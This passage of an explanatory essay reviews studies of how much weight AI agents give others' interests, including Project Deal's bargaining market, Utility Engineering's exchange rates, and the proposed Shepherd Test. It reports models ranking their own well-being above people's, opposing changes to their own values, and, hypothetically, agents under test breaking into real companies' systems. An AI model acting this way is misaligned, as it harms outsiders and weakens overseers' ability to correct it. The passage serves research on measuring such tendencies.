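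This looks like stronger evidence of indifference than the games with points, because o3 had nothing to lose by helping. But o3 and GPT-5-mini had begun to write about trades and swaps, although the simulation had no market. An agent that believes it is in a market may think that giving information away means losing a bargaining chip. It would then be overestimating B, and its w might be above zero, though that didn't help whoever needed the information. The difference between o3 and the other two shows that capable models don't have to behave this way.

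### Stronger models bargaining with weaker ones

In most of these games, the players have equal power. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where some agents were clearly more capable than others. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. The agents negotiated without consulting anyone. In two of the four versions of the market, each employee had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

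Employees represented by Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $35 when Haiku was. The employees didn't seem to notice the difference, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made for them.

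Anthropic assigned the models at random, so luckier employees or better goods are unlikely to explain the gap. But the experiment measured skill rather than concern for others. An agent selling a ruby for its owner is supposed to get a good price, so getting one doesn't show that it disregards the buyer's interests. A lawyer who beats a weaker opponent may likewise still wish him well. The result matters more for people represented by a weaker agent, who might not know they were losing and so might not complain.

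In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts while each side held private information. More capable models created more value for the two sides to divide, but the split depended heavily on which companies had made the two models. A model's maker could matter more than its capability, so a weaker model might do well against a stronger one from another company.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some negotiators good alternatives and plenty of time, and others poor alternatives and a pressing deadline. The models conceded more in the stronger position than in the weaker one. This resembles the behaviour of the people who became more generous towards a partner with no power at all, but it probably wasn't generosity. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, which suggests that the models were mostly ignoring who had the advantage. An agent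 that overlooks its power may become less accommodating once it gets better at bargaining.

### Trading human welfare against AI welfare

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models directly whose interests they would put first. The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and told them to choose one. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then fitted scores, called utilities, that best explained the choices.

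Their method treats each outcome's utility as slightly random. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a larger difference brings the probability closer to 0% or 100%. The more capable models were more consistent. The largest ones chose in a circle, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that were checked.

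To compare lives or years of healthy life, Mazeika and colleagues varied the amounts and fitted a curve for each group of beneficiaries:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a model assigns N healthy years a utility of a ln N + b, where a is 1 for everyone and b is 2 for the model itself and 1 for a stranger. One year for the model then has a utility of 2, so the model values it as much as e, or about 2.7, years for the stranger. If b for the model were 3.3, it would value one of its own years as much as about ten of the stranger's.

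By this method, GPT-4o's choices ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people. They also treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American lives. Because the amounts varied, these figures estimate how much more weight a model gives one side, which the earlier choices between one human and one chimpanzee couldn't show.

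These results still don't show that w falls with capability, because the finding that a model ranked its own well-being above people's is for GPT-4o alone. When Mazeika and colleagues compared models, the results were mixed. More capable models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though there were exceptions. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which is good or bad for people depending on the values.

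#### Do the answers measure values?

Small changes in how a model answers can greatly alter such exchange rates, enough to turn a mild preference into a shocking one. In the example with healthy years, adding 1.3 to b multiplied the rate by almost four because the curve is logarithmic.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task a model is doing affects its answers. They asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models' preferences stayed in broadly the same order, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of ten to one could easily become about four to one or 25 to one when the task changed. The answers changed most on subjective questions, including those about harm to others and the model's own preservation.

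Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results survived changes such as rewording and translation, but those changes kept the model on the same task. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the exchange rates describe a model's behavior in one context rather than a fixed set of values. This makes it risky to treat GPT-4o's answers as its real opinion of people. Similarly, a model that gives reassuring answers in a test might rank people lower during a different task.

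A model also gives up nothing when it answers a hypothetical question, whereas the weight an agent gives to others' interests depends on what it actually gives up for them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore tests which real tasks models choose, and it cites research in which models' behaviour often diverged from the values they reported. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checked whether models do better work for outcomes they claim to prefer, such as saving 60 people rather than two. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of results without knowing which outcome was at stake, and the models' work was not reliably better for the preferred outcomes.

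That null result is hard to interpret, since a model may already be doing its best work in both cases, or the claim that lives depend on its work may be unconvincing. But it is a reason for caution about the main finding in *Utility Engineering*. If a model's stated preference for 60 lives over two doesn't affect how well it works, its stated preference for itself over a middle-class American may not affect what it does either.

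### The Shepherd Test

A direct test would be to give a capable system some power over a weaker one and observe how it uses that power. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes such a test but reports no experiments. It is called the Shepherd Test, after the shepherd who protects a flock but sometimes kills animals in it.

In one thought experiment, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot earns rewards only for keeping the home clean, safe and efficient, and no rule tells it how to treat the others. It might help the cleaning robot get unstuck, or it might keep the pet away from its charger to save electricity.

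The test scores the stronger agent from 0 to 1 on four measures:

- instrumentalization, meaning how much it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- control over what they do
- care that brings it no direct benefit
- the priority it gives to its own preservation

To pass, an agent must reach a threshold on every measure. The thresholds for instrumentalization, control and self-preservation are far above 0.5, while the threshold for care is between two unspecified limits.

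This formula fits badly with the test's purpose. Bouneffouf and colleagues want a tool for keeping superintelligent systems accountable to people, and write that an AI that passed would avoid "domesticating" humans. But a robot that looked after the toy and the pet and never exploited them would fail because it would score close to zero on instrumentalization, while one that used them ruthlessly, controlled them completely and helped them a little could pass. The written description also includes a measure of whether the agent can justify its actions ethically, but the formula has self-preservation instead.

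The test makes more sense as a warning. Bouneffouf and colleagues call the ability to manipulate, nurture and use weaker agents a potentially dangerous threshold, and a high score could indicate that a system had crossed it. Even then, the score would combine what a system can do with what it chooses to do. A pass shouldn't count as a certificate of good behaviour, although Bouneffouf and colleagues also suggest "Shepherd-compliant certification" as a direction for governance.

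Their household could still be used for a better experiment. Researchers could vary how much battery power the main robot needs to rescue the toy. If the robot helps when the rescue takes 2% of its battery but not when it takes 10%, they would have a rough estimate of how much weight it gives the toy. They could then repeat the test with more capable versions of the robot, and with some weaker agents that can retaliate and some that can't.

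### If an agent under test harms outsiders

An agent might also harm people who have no part in a test, for example by breaking into a real business's computers while a developer tests its hacking skills. The agent might do this because it is indifferent to the business, but it might instead be pursuing a high score or have misjudged the situation.

If the agent breaks in because it expects a higher score, that expected gain increases B. The break-in is then weak evidence of how much the agent cares about the business, just as the flooded valley was weak evidence of how much the builder cared about ants.

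An agent might also cause harm because it misjudges the situation. If it has practised on hundreds of imaginary companies, it may mistake a real one for part of the exercise and estimate the harm, h, as zero. Investigators can look for this mistake in the agent's written reasoning. A mistaken agent might describe its target as fictional, while an indifferent one might know that the company is real and never mention what the attack would do to it. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of why an agent acted.

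Comparing two models this way raises another problem. Suppose an older model completed an attack on an outsider in 6% of its test runs, and a newer, more capable model did so in 27%.

A completed attack requires both the willingness to try and the ability to succeed, so these results don't by themselves show that the more capable model cared less about outsiders. If both models had tried in 30% of their runs, and the older one had succeeded in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%, the results would have been exactly the same. The more capable model would then have been far more dangerous without being any more willing to do harm. But the newer model might also have tried more often, either because its training differed or because it was better at spotting opportunities. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help to tell these explanations apart.
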